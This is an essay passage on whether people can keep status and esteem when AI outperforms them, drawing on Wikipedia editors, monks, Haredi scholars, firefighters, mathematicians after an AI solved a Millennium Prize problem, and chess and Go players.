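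When an article takes little effort to write, it is weaker evidence of commitment and, on Willer's theory, should earn its writer less status. Checking articles is still laborious and valuable, but it is less visible and harder for beginners. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) describes interviews with 16 editors who had used AI. Experienced editors could use it to explore new topics, but newcomers missed out on the simple tasks through which people used to learn the community's standards, and had to make editorial judgments before they were ready. Graduates face a similar problem if AI does the work that firms used to give to junior staff.

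Activity has also fallen in some of the places where Wikipedia editors build a reputation. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, edits to English Wikipedia's project pages, where editors discuss policy and organize work, fell by 22% relative to edits to articles. The number of people editing those pages fell by 12.9%. The timing does not prove that AI caused these declines. On article discussion pages, the number of new users rose relative to articles.

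Larger editions of Wikipedia have mostly restricted AI. AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026) reported Jimmy Wales's position in June. Editors also enforce the norm informally. Henner wrote his essay with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude, and some editors criticized him for not disclosing this prominently enough when he first published it.

Such rules can keep the ranking human, but they cannot bring back readers. Page views fell from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025, and the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) expects the recent decline to last. Henner points out that editors know their work matters because they can see people reading it. He thinks their work probably reaches more people than ever through chatbots and search results, but those people never visit the site. If so, the public still needs the editors but is becoming less aware of them.

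### Whether a service keeps its prestige when nobody needs it

Machines could become better than emergency volunteers at their work, even while the public still admires the volunteers. Something similar happened to volunteer fire companies in nineteenth-century American cities. These companies had uniforms, parades and fierce rivalries, and enough standing to launch political careers, including that of William Tweed, the notorious boss of New York's Democratic Party. Dozens of men worked the pumps by hand. Steam engines, which Cincinnati adopted in 1853, needed only a few operators, and over the next decades most big cities replaced their volunteers with small paid departments, as New York did in 1865.

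Prestige did not keep volunteer firefighters from being replaced by paid departments. Their reputation had already suffered because rival companies brawled in the streets, sometimes while a building burned, and insurers wanted professionals. But cities had tolerated the brawling for years while they depended on volunteers to work the pumps. Small towns could not afford a paid department, so volunteers there kept both the work and the respect.

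Lifeboat crews might keep their prestige for longer because it depends so much on rare emergencies. If robot boats handled the routine calls, people could still admire the volunteers as long as they believed that the robots would someday fail. But if a drone could reliably reach a sinking yacht first, a coxswain who took six people out into the same gale would be risking their lives for nothing, and their families would want to know why. The town might keep the station as a tradition and turn out to watch launches in summer. It is harder to imagine people hurrying to join, as the villagers of Mousehole did the day after the Penlee lifeboat disaster because they knew that the next ship in trouble might have nobody else to call.

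## Monks and religious scholars who hold rank without wages

Machines threaten a monk's standing less than a lifeboat crew's. The crew would lose much of its standing if a drone could reach every sinking yacht first, but the people who honor a monk believe that his prayers help them, and no engineer can show that a machine prays better. Religious communities have ranked their members by things other than earnings for many centuries, often while living on other people's money, so they show how such a ranking can last and what can end it.

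### How Benedict ranked his monks

Benedict of Nursia wrote his Rule in Italy in about 530, and monks throughout western Europe came to live by it, according to the Medieval Sourcebook's *The Rule of St. Benedict*. Under chapter 63, reproduced in the Erie Benedictines' *Community Rank* (2026), a monk's rank depends on when he entered, how virtuously he lives and what the abbot decides. The date of entry normally settles it, so a man who arrived at the second hour of the day ranks below one who arrived at the first, whatever their ages or former positions. Monks stood in choir and went up to communion by rank, so everyone could see the order several times a day.

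Benedict ranked monks mainly by when they entered the monastery, so a monk had little to gain by outshining his neighbor. He could still lose his place if he came late to prayers, where latecomers stood last, or if he left the monastery and came back, which put him at the bottom again. The abbot could also move monks up or down, but Benedict warned him not to do so arbitrarily, since he would have to answer to God for his decisions.

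Benedict had his monks work with their hands for several hours a day because he thought idleness was bad for the soul and the monastery had to feed itself. This work did not raise a monk's rank. *St. Benedict's Rule for Monasteries*, in Leonard Doyle's translation, requires a craftsman who grows proud because he thinks his skill enriches the monastery to give up his craft until he humbles himself. Benedict would rather lose the income than let earnings become a source of standing. Birth did not raise a monk's rank either. A freeborn monk did not go ahead of a former slave for being freeborn, and nobles who gave a son to the monastery had to swear never to give him property.

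The Monastery of the Holy Cross, a Benedictine house in Chicago, describes the ladder of humility in chapter 7 of the Rule of Saint Benedict as the center of the Rule. A monk climbs it by lowering himself, and by the seventh step he sincerely believes he is worse than everyone else. Under the Rule, monks chose their abbot for his wisdom and way of life, even if he ranked last. He had to consult all the monks, including the youngest, on important matters, but he made the decisions alone. If the monks picked someone who would tolerate their vices, the local bishop or neighboring abbots were supposed to overrule them.

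Later monasteries often ignored these checks. Kings and nobles installed abbots of their own choosing, and noble families used monasteries to provide for spare children. Manual work also became a mark of low rank again. In the twelfth century the Cistercians, who wanted to return to strict observance of the Rule, left most of the farming to lay brothers. These brothers lived apart from the choir monks and could not vote for the abbot.

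### What lay people got for their gifts

Weber compared religious gifts to musical ones. Most people have a modest amount, and a few, whom he called virtuosi, pursue salvation with a rigor others cannot match. Virtuosi form a status group that people enter through practice rather than birth. Churches that offered salvation to everyone distrusted them, since a hermit's efforts might suggest that ordinary worship was not enough. Monasteries, however, gave virtuosi a recognized place.

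The sociologist Ilana Silber (1995), in *Virtuosity, charisma, and social order*, asked how such people got along with the societies that fed them. She compared medieval Catholicism with Theravada Buddhism, the tradition of Sri Lanka, Burma and Thailand. She combined Weber's idea with the French anthropologist Marcel Mauss's theory that a gift obliges the recipient to give something back. In both religions, lay people gave monks material support and honor and received spiritual benefits in return.

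Theravada monks traditionally may not farm or handle money, so they walk through the village each morning with their bowls. A villager who gives them rice earns merit toward a better rebirth, and the holier the monk, the greater the merit. The monk does not thank her, because she is the one who has benefited. He ranks among other monks by how long ago he was ordained, much as a Benedictine does, and even a king is supposed to bow to him.

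Medieval lords gave monks land, and the monks prayed for the souls of the lords and their relatives. Until about 1100, monks also served as missionaries, royal secretaries, librarians and estate managers, according to *Augustine of Hippo and St Benedict Readings*, so part of their standing came from skills that few other people had.

Several things kept these exchanges stable. Lay people believed they needed what the monks offered and could not easily provide it themselves while raising families. Monks were celibate, so a lord could honor them without creating a rival dynasty. Donors could not check whether prayer worked, but they could see how strictly the monks lived, and this sacrifice was evidence of commitment, as in Willer's experiments on volunteers. But gifts made a strict life harder to maintain, and when a monastery grew rich and comfortable, donors often turned to a newer and poorer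 order.

Monks could also refuse alms, which denied the donors merit. In 1990 and again in 2007, Burmese monks turned their bowls upside down to refuse alms from soldiers' families. The generals were alarmed enough to raid monasteries and arrest monks, but they stayed in power.

In England the exchange ended within a few years. In the early 1530s the country had nearly 900 religious houses with about 12,000 members. Protestants were by then attacking the belief that prayers could help the dead. The pamphleteer Simon Fish argued in 1529 that the clergy had invented purgatory, where souls supposedly suffered before reaching heaven, to extract money from the living. People who agreed with him saw monks simply as landlords. Henry VIII wanted the monks' wealth and obedience, and he closed the smaller houses from 1536 and the last of the others by 1540.

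Many people still valued the monks. Tens of thousands of northerners rebelled in 1536, partly to defend the monasteries, and Henry VIII executed the leaders. He and his successors sold most of the monastic land to nobles and gentry, who had good reason to oppose giving it back. When Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, she could refound only a handful of houses.

The form of the gifts mattered, as did the loss of belief. Monks with permanent endowments no longer depended on their neighbors' good opinion, but they owned property worth seizing, whereas monks who lived on gifts of food had little for a king to confiscate. Burmese monasteries also accumulated land, however, so the contrast between the two religions is less clear-cut. The historian Michael Aung-Thwin has argued that Burmese kings "purified" the monkhood from time to time partly to get the land back.

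### Full-time scholars in Israel

Haredi, or ultra-Orthodox, men in Israel are the main modern example of people who hold high rank without earning much. They study the Talmud and its commentaries in a yeshiva, and after marriage many continue full time in a kollel, which pays them a small stipend from state funds and donations. In eastern Europe, only the most gifted students could do this as adults, usually because a rich father-in-law paid, but Israeli Haredim expect it of men in general. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) puts the number of yeshiva and kollel students at about 169,000 in 2023, up 83% in ten years.

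When most men study, studying alone doesn't make a man stand out. His rank depends on which yeshiva accepted him, what his teachers think of his mind, and whether he can say something new about a hard passage. His family's origins matter too. Leading yeshivas run by Jews of European descent have long limited the number of students from Middle Eastern and North African families, and anger at such treatment helped create the political party Shas in 1984.

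Scholarly rank greatly improves a man's marriage prospects. The Talmud advises a man to sell everything he has, if he must, to marry his daughter to a scholar. Matchmakers ask how well a young man studies, and a bride's parents may pay more toward an apartment to get a better student. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) found that Haredim typically buy a first home at 24 or 25, compared with 31 or 32 for other Jews. Few could buy that young without their parents' money. A son who leaves study for a job or the army usually gets a less desirable match and may hurt his siblings' chances too. Collier saw the same thing in other groups where respect came from belonging.

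Haredi wives earn much of their families' income. Haredi schools prepare girls for employment and boys for the yeshiva, so 77% of girls but only 16% of boys take any of the state's school-leaving exams. Haredi women earn slightly more per hour than Haredi men, at 76 shekels against 71. Haredi couples have reversed the arrangement Veblen described in middle-class households, where a husband worked so that his wife could display leisure. But a wife gets less honor from her salary than from her husband's learning. She cannot become the head of a yeshiva, and Haredi parties have traditionally refused to run women for parliament.

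The employment figures in this table are from Regev and Miletzky, and the others are from Cahaner and Malach.

| | Haredim | Other Jews in Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Men in work, 2025 | 53% | 86% |
| Women in work, 2025 | 81% | 83% |
| Families in poverty, 2023 | 33% | 14% |
| Gross household income per month, 2022 | 14,816 shekels | 24,466 shekels |
| Households short of adequate food, 2024 | 25% | 19% |
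| Adults who volunteer | 40% | 23% |

Haredim are much poorer than other Jews, yet about a quarter of each group is satisfied with its economic situation. In surveys by Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics, Haredim have regularly reported being more satisfied with their lives than other Jews. But people who were unhappy enough to leave no longer count as Haredim, and some who stayed may feel that complaining is disloyal. The surveys also cannot show how much of the satisfaction comes from scholarly rank, since faith, large families and neighbors who help one another could also explain it.

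### Why men with poor families keep studying

In *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice*, the economist Eli Berman (2000) tried to explain why poor fathers chose the yeshiva over a job. Israeli Haredi men at the time studied until age 40 on average. The military deferment for students does not fully explain this, because most kept studying long after they were exempt from service. Piety does not fully explain it either, because Haredi men in other countries seldom studied full time past 25.

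Berman argued that the community works like a mutual insurance club. Members lend one another money without interest and support families in trouble. This generosity attracts people who would take more than they give, so the club needs a way to keep them out. Only a committed man will study for years without a salary, and doing so shows the others that they can rely on him.

Suppose membership is worth $90,000 to a committed man and $50,000 to a half-hearted one, and a year of study costs either of them $10,000 in lost wages. If the community expects slightly more than five years of study, the half-hearted man stays away and the committed man comes out nearly $40,000 ahead. In general, the community must ask for slightly more than

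s = (b + g) / w

years, where b is what membership is worth to the half-hearted man, g is any government subsidy to members, and w is the wage a member gives up each year.

If the government then gives every member $20,000, the community has to require slightly more than seven years out of work to keep the half-hearted man out, two more than before. The committed man receives $20,000 more and gives up $20,000 more in wages, so he is no better off. This simplifies a result in Berman's 1998 working paper, where subsidies to a club that requires sacrifice lead it to require more.

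Israel's experience since then broadly fits. About a third of Haredi men had jobs in 2002. After the government cut child allowances and promoted employment, the share rose to more than half by 2015 but has hardly risen since. Cahaner and Malach think that increased state support for students helped stop the rise. But people tend to do more of anything they are paid for, so the figures do not prove that study works as a signal. The military draft also keeps some men in the yeshiva. The Jewish Virtual Library cites a 2020 survey in which 20% to 33% of young Haredi men would have left for a job if the age of exemption had been lower.

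If Berman is right, AI would weaken study as a signal, because its value as a signal depends on giving up wages. If the most a man could earn were $1,000 a year, the community in the example would have to ask for more than 50 years of study. It would do better to demand some other sacrifice, such as giving up entertainment or contact with outsiders. Haredi communities already restrict both, so they might tighten those rules rather than require more study.

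### Rabbis who can deliver votes

Haredi scholars have a good deal of political influence, and little of it comes from their labor. Cahaner and Malach report that the two main Haredi parties, Shas and United Torah Judaism, raised their combined vote share from 8.2% in 1992 to 14.1% in 2022. Their lawmakers usually follow the instructions of senior rabbis, who owe their authority largely to their learning. This discipline makes the parties valuable partners when neither side has a majority.

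That happened in the election of October 27, 2026. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc won 53 of the 120 seats and his opponents won 48, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel election results* (2026). United Torah Judaism, which had seven seats, then declined to endorse either side's candidate, as Lubell and Cornwell (2026) reported in *Netanyahu's position weakens as ultra-Orthodox party withholds support*. Opposition leader Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief, had promised during the campaign to draft Haredi men. The party's seven seats would bring him to only 55, so he would still need help from other parties, but he began to negotiate.

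By December 3, negotiators were discussing a permanent draft exemption for Torah students in a new Basic Law, which has constitutional force, while everyone else would have to enlist, according to Israel National News' *How a draft exemption for haredi yeshiva students will become law* (2026). Israel National News' *Eisenkot's sweeping offer to the haredim* (2026) reported that United Torah Judaism would also get posts that would let it block legislation and the state budget. The deal depended on two rabbis in their nineties, Dov Lando and Moshe Hillel Hirsch, who had already rejected two drafts, according to the Associated Press' *Eisenkot's coalition talks hinge on 2 ultra-Orthodox rabbis* (2026).

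i24NEWS's *Eisenkot's conscription deal sparks Yashar backlash over sweeping exemptions* (2026) reported that several of Eisenkot's own lawmakers called the concessions "spitting in the faces of those who serve." His representatives replied that changing the government required compromise. As of December 4, the rabbis had not given their answer.

This influence has limits. People close to United Torah Judaism worried that once Eisenkot was in office, they could punish him for breaking his promises but not make him keep them. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2024 that the government could not keep exempting yeshiva students from military service, and the Israel Democracy Institute has described the government's refusal to enforce the ruling as an unprecedented crisis. The army says it is short of soldiers, and fewer than 10% of Haredi men serve. According to All Israel News, Haredim make up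 23.5% of Israelis eligible for service and could reach 40% by 2050.

Other Israelis also pay for much of the system. Sokol (2025) reported in The Times of Israel that Haredim were 14% of working-age people but generated only 4% of tax revenue in 2023. Many Haredim believe that Torah study protects the country as surely as soldiers do, but most other Israelis disagree and see men living at their expense while their own children risk being killed. The scholars' influence has therefore not earned them respect from outsiders, and using it to defend the exemption has probably lost them some. Regev and Miletzky suspect that the conflict is also making Haredim withdraw further, which may be one reason the men's employment rate fell from 55% in 2023 to 53% in 2025.

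If machines did most of the work, taxpayers would have less reason to resent people who studied all day, but they would still resent exempting them from military service as long as the army needed people.

### What a secular community could copy

A group can rank people by seniority without religious doctrine. Alcoholics Anonymous gives members tokens for months and years of sobriety, and newcomers seek guidance from people who have been sober longer. A member who relapses usually starts counting again from the first day, much as Benedict's Rule gave the lowest rank to a monk who left and returned. These ranks mean a lot to members, but outsiders seldom know about them.

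Demanding sacrifices from members seems to work less well without religion. For *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), the anthropologist Richard Sosis and the psychologist Eric Bressler studied 83 nineteenth-century American communes, which asked members to give up things like alcohol, meat or private property. Among the religious communes, but not the secular ones, those that demanded more lasted longer. People may accept an arbitrary rule more readily if they think God made it, while a secular group has to keep explaining why the rule is worth following.

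Shared belief also protects religious rank from comparison with machines, a protection that secular scholars credited for their discoveries lack. A chatbot can find a Talmudic source faster than any scholar, but Jewish law commands a man to do the studying himself, and he fulfills that duty whether or not a machine can outperform him.

The kibbutzim, Israel's collective farms, are the best-known secular attempt to separate rank from pay. Members received roughly equal incomes and gave the most respect to hard workers, so rank still depended on work. Members could not take a share of the property if they left, which discouraged them from leaving. Even so, the economist Ran Abramitzky found that those who could earn the most elsewhere were especially likely to go. After a debt crisis in the 1980s, most kibbutzim eventually introduced unequal pay. AI might make such communities easier to hold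 together, because members would have fewer well-paid jobs to leave for.

Making it hard to leave holds a community together, but it hurts members who would be happier elsewhere. A Haredi man who leaves may lose his family's goodwill and often knows little of the mathematics or English that would help him find a job. Leaving is easier in Thai Buddhism, where many men become monks for a few weeks or months, usually before they marry, and return to ordinary life more respected than before. But that respect may depend on the monks who stay for life, so an order made up entirely of short-term members might give its members little status.

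A secular community could also avoid excluding women. Ranking by seniority works just as well for nuns, and some medieval abbesses governed large estates. But the wider religions still rank women below men. Under the traditional Theravada rules, a nun ordained for a hundred years must bow to a monk ordained that day. Haredi scholars depend on their wives' wages, so a basic income could free women to study full time too, but it would not make the men accept them as scholars.

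A basic income would also let anyone live like a monk without donors. His livelihood would be safe if a king took his land or the village lost its faith, but people would lose much of their reason to honor him. Villagers who fill a monk's bowl every morning see how he lives and have a stake in believing that he is holy. Taxpayers who help fund a stranger's basic income may never learn whether he prays.

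## Standing in science, mathematics and games once machines do better

Machines now prove theorems that the best mathematicians could not. Mathematicians and other scientists rank one another by discoveries rather than earnings, so they offer an early test of what happens to such a ranking when AI makes the discoveries. Chess players' ranking has survived even though machines have been stronger since the 1990s. The outcome in mathematics may differ because proofs and games serve different purposes.

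### How academia pays in recognition

In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why scientists, who are supposed to care about the truth, fight so bitterly over who found it first, as Newton and Leibniz did for years over the calculus. He answered that science rewards discovery with recognition. A scientist normally gets credit for a discovery by publishing it, but then anyone can use it for free, and she keeps only other scientists' acknowledgment that it was hers. The most lasting acknowledgment is a name on the discovery itself, as with Halley's comet. A few scientists win prizes, and most get only citations in their colleagues' papers. In *The Scientific Community* (1965), another sociologist, Warren Hagstrom, compared this to an exchange of gifts. Researchers call their papers "contributions," and journals seldom pay for them.

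Journals ask other researchers in the field to review a paper before publishing it, so standing comes from the few people who can judge the work, some of whom are the author's rivals. Universities then hire researchers whose peers rate them highly. Mathematicians therefore get their jobs largely because they already have some standing, unlike bank clerks, whose standing comes from the job.

Whoever comes second usually gets little credit, and better-known scientists get more credit than others for similar work. Merton called this second pattern the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. His 1968 article drew heavily on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who said they got too much credit for joint work. Merton later admitted that Zuckerman should have been his coauthor.

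*Nobel and Novice* (Huber and colleagues, 2022) shows how strongly an author's reputation can affect peer review. Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper that the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith had written with a little-known colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) shows that early luck can also have lasting effects. It compared young Dutch researchers who had narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much funding, partly because the losers applied less often.

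### Mathematics after AI solved a famous problem

In early September 2026, an AI from OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that had each carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. A week later, 25 holders of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, protested, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (2026). One of them, Terence Tao, posted their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), on his blog. Over 7,000 people signed it within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

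The medalists accepted that AI could solve major problems but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem almost always contained new ideas, and mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying them until students could learn them from a textbook. The medalists wrote that AI companies rush to announce solutions without properly explaining them or crediting earlier work. They also warned that ideas from AI would never become fully alive unless mathematicians were willing to develop them.

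William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, complained in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that his colleagues cared too much about "theorem-credits" and too little about helping one another understand. As a young man, he had proved a series of striking results about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years most people had left the field, and mathematicians were advising students to avoid it because Thurston was cleaning it out. He thought people left because his papers were hard to learn from and gave answers when other people wanted understanding, not because he had exhausted the subject. AI could drive people out of many fields at once in the same way.

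Some leading mathematicians disagreed with the declaration. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, wrote that some mathematicians solve problems mainly to gain understanding, while others, including him, seek understanding mainly to solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist who also did not sign, most enjoys being the first to solve a hard problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He also fears for the field. Rewarding mathematicians for understanding would not restore the chance to be first that people like him are losing.

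The economist Joshua Gans was less sympathetic in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026). He pointed out that mathematicians had set up the prizes themselves and had never excluded computers, and that nobody wrote a sad letter when the reclusive Grigori Perelman solved another of the seven problems in 2002. He added that if the benefit lies in searching for a solution, mathematicians can still search without looking at the answer.

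Perelman's case supports the medalists more than Gans allows. His papers were terse, and several teams spent about three years filling in the details, so other mathematicians had plenty to learn and earn credit for. Perelman turned down the Fields Medal and the million dollars, saying that Richard Hamilton, whose methods he had built on, deserved as much credit as he did. An AI that solves the next problem before anyone has absorbed the last solution leaves people less time to work out such details.

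Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medalists that what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for example, covers thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what AI produces. That would give people something useful to do, but only while they explain AI's proofs better than AI does.

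### Credit for a machine's proof

If a machine finds a proof, mathematicians have to decide whether anyone should get credit for it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026) holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans, and it asks authors to disclose their use of AI. A group of mathematicians, historians and computer scientists wrote it, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Mathematicians have no recognized say in what AI companies decide, so the group could only call on those who work with the companies to uphold the same standards there.

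Earlier computer proofs caused less trouble over credit. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colors are enough for any map. Critics questioned whether this was a real proof, but nobody suggested crediting the computer. Since about 1990 the mathematician Doron Zeilberger has listed his computer as an author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, which his colleagues mostly treat as a joke that makes a serious point.

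Merton's account may explain why the new cases are more serious. Researchers give their discoveries away in return for credit, which they use to get jobs. A company that takes the credit uses it as advertising. The Leiden group complained that companies announce results in press releases, often without a paper that others could evaluate, exaggerate what the AI did, and play down the earlier human work. Students and young researchers would suffer most because they have no reputation yet.

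If humans get all the credit even when AI does nearly all the work, a person could become the author of an important theorem by typing in a question. The rule preserves a ranking among people only if mathematicians can tell what each person contributed.

### Ranking people by what they understand

Asking an author to explain a proof is one way to find out whether they understand it. The Leiden group suggested that mathematical organizations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in AI-produced proofs. The group wanted to keep proofs reliable, but such a rule would also make it harder to publish a theorem without understanding it.

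The group also worried that universities and funders would start to reward the use of AI for its own sake. Researchers who lacked access to the technology, or did not want to use it, would then fall behind no matter how well they understood their subject.

Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist who helped write the Leiden Declaration, told The Washington Post that mathematicians might put more emphasis on choosing research directions, creating definitions and judging which ideas are deep (*For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026). Collas went further, arguing that the kind of results machines now produce was always a by-product of mathematical work that mathematicians had mistaken for the main product (*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, 2026).

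If the profession moves in this direction, mathematicians will rank people by how well they explain a result and judge its importance, as well as by whether they found it first. These abilities are harder to measure than priority. A proof has a date, and an expert can check whether it is right, but experts often disagree about which ideas are deep. They may rely on reputation instead, as the reviewers of Smith's paper apparently did, especially if AI puts peer review under as much pressure as the Leiden group fears. The new ranking could then strengthen the Matthew effect. An author can also copy an AI's explanation of a proof, though it is harder to answer an hour of questions without understanding the proof.

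AI may also come to explain proofs and choose problems better than people do. Mathematicians could still examine one another without computers, but they would then be testing what a person can do unaided, as chess players have done for decades.

### Chess and Go after machines won

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about ten years the best human players had no real chance against the best programs. Chess remained popular, and the website Chess.com had over 200 million registered accounts by 2025, although many were surely inactive. The pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* caused much of the site's growth, but stronger machines evidently did not prevent it. Programs also play tournaments against one another at a far higher level than people can reach, but these draw much smaller audiences.

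Prize money for the world chess championship has fallen. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990. In 2024 Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for $2.5 million, which was worth about a third as much after inflation. Machines may not be the cause, since the rivalry between Kasparov and Karpov was unusually famous, and today's stars can also earn money from streaming. The public still honors winners. When Gukesh became champion at 18, his home state of Tamil Nadu gave him another 50 million rupees, or nearly $600,000.

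The ranking of human chess players lasts because the rules keep machines out, but those rules are hard to enforce when a phone plays better than any human. In 2019, grandmaster Igors Rausis was photographed using a phone in a toilet during a tournament. He admitted cheating, and the international federation took away his title. Suspicion can also damage honest games. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, left a tournament in 2022 after losing to Hans Niemann, whom he suspected of cheating. Niemann admitted having cheated online when he was younger but denied ever cheating at the board, and nobody has shown that he did.

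Correspondence chess, in which players take days over each move, shows what happens when a game's international federation lets players use computers. Nearly all top-level games now end in draws, and few people outside this small community could name a champion.

Go players faced the same problem later and more suddenly. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an opponent he could not defeat. He told The New York Times in 2024 that he could no longer enjoy the game. He had learned Go as an art, and he thought people had lost some of their awe at human originality.

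Other players used the machines to improve. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Human play had improved little for decades, then improved markedly after AlphaGo. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these tended to be better than the new moves players had tried before AlphaGo. So the players were doing more than memorizing the machine's moves.

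In another study of professional games, Choi, Kang and colleagues found that the improvement was largest early in the game and that young players gained the most. An older player could therefore lose rank because his rivals learned faster from the machine, even though no machine competed in tournaments. Chess players similarly complain about having to memorize computer analysis of openings. Carlsen and others promote a version of chess that shuffles the starting positions, which makes this preparation less useful.

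### A life built around games

If people can enjoy a game and earn respect for playing it long after machines surpass them, perhaps games could replace work more generally. The Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits took this idea seriously in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." A game needs a goal, rules that forbid the easiest way of reaching it, and players who accept those rules because they make the game possible. A golfer, for example, wants the ball in the hole but agrees to get it there with a club instead of dropping it in by hand.

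Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines meet every need and have answered every scientific question. One inhabitant, John Striver, wants to build houses, and another, William Seeker, wants to be a scientist. Machines can give Striver a house at once, and Seeker could look up anything he wished to discover. Both choose to do the work themselves anyway, and by Suits's definition they are playing games. Mathematicians who worked on a solved problem without looking at the answer, as Gans suggests they could, would be doing the same thing as Seeker.

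In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the Irish philosopher John Danaher made the fullest recent case for a life built around games, in a broad sense that includes any activity whose stakes people set for themselves. He thought most people would be better off without their jobs, but worried that machines would also take over science and other activities through which people do good or find out what is true, so that human effort would no longer make much difference to the world. People could try to keep up by merging with the technology, but Danaher thought this would be uncertain and would prolong the competition he wanted to escape. Games would let people develop skills, make friends and achieve difficult things. Danaher accepted that players would not cure diseases, but thought they could still live well.

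Cordasco and Véliz, who doubt that people can take pride in preserved jobs, also see promise in games. They argue that a game played for its own sake is meaningful, unlike a job done only for the sake of having one. A mountaineer enjoys reaching the summit on foot even though she could have taken a helicopter. But they suspect that a life of only games would feel rather empty, because people want to help one another. They would combine play with what they call a life of excellence, an idea from Aristotle, in which people try to be excellent parents, friends and citizens. People might use the time freed from work to join citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people debate public decisions. Cordasco and Véliz expect people who do these things well to earn respect. They also warn that powerful people might take up the life of play and leave women and minorities to do the caring.

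Their defense of games does not easily extend to games as a source of status. Following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, they hold that someone who plays to impress other people misses much of what makes a game good. If games became the main way to earn respect, many people would play to impress others. Someone with an ordinary job can ignore a low chess rating, but it might bother him a great deal if he had no other source of status.

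The main objection to a life of games is that winning a game matters less than contributing to a shared effort. If groups give esteem for such contributions, as Ridgeway argues, a woman who cures a disease should rank above one who wins at chess. Gukesh's reward suggests that the public can still see a champion as a contributor, since millions of Indians felt he was playing for them. Most players represent only themselves, and nobody but their opponents and friends cares how they do.

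Suits anticipated the objection. Near the end of the book, his Grasshopper has a vision in which the people of utopia learn that they have only been playing games, and many decide that such lives are not worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by machines and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again, and eventually they ban the machines.

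### Why AI may spoil proofs more than chess

A few weeks before his post about the mathematicians, Gans published a model that helps explain why they were upset. *Replaceable but Employed* (2026) concerns workers who value, besides pay, producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. A machine that can do their task reduces that difference even if nobody uses the machine, though what the workers produce is still just as useful.

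Suppose a translator will take a job only if her pay and satisfaction are together worth at least $200 a day. Producing useful translations is worth $20 a day to her, and knowing that the translations depend on her is worth $30, so an employer can hire her for $150. Then a company shows in public that its machine translates just as well. She loses the $30 of satisfaction and now needs $180 in pay. The machine costs $160 a day to run, so it can now compete with her, which it couldn't before. If the developer charges $179, it makes $19 a day while the employer pays $29 more than before. The same translations now cost society $10 a day more, because the demonstration removed the satisfaction that had made her cheaper to hire than the machine was to run.

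The translator may bear part of the loss. If her old contract paid $170 a day, she was getting $20 more than she needed to stay. She would lose that $20, and the employer would have to pay only $10 more a day to keep her. Workers at firms that never buy the machine can suffer too, and the developer has no reason to consider their loss. Gans distinguishes a machine's quality, which improves what it produces, from its public prominence, which only makes human work feel less valuable.

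Gans finds that developers have an extra incentive to automate work that people find meaningful and do for modest pay, which describes academic mathematics well. The Leiden group also complained that companies use mathematics to advertise AI systems they sell for other purposes, which resembles the public demonstration in Gans's model. If the model is right, his advice to keep working on solved problems is harder to follow than he suggested, because mathematicians who did so would know that nothing depended on their success.

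Some experimental evidence points the same way, though it does not test the model. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to rate slogans for a campaign encouraging people to drink more water. All participants saw the same slogans, but some were told that an AI had written them and others that a human professional had. Those told it was an AI found the task slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. They were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan of their own, a fall of about 13%, mainly among the Dutch participants. Nikolova and colleagues note that an earlier study, which used a different task, found the opposite effect on effort. Both experiments involved a few minutes of work, and a mathematician who has spent twenty years on a problem may well react more strongly.

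Chess players should lose less standing than mathematicians, because a chess game settles which of two people plays better that day, and a stronger program cannot settle that for them. They can also play again tomorrow. A proof settles a question for everyone, so once a machine has found one, the world has little need for a mathematician to find it again. Mathematicians cannot keep competing over the same famous problem, since only one person or machine can be the first to solve it.

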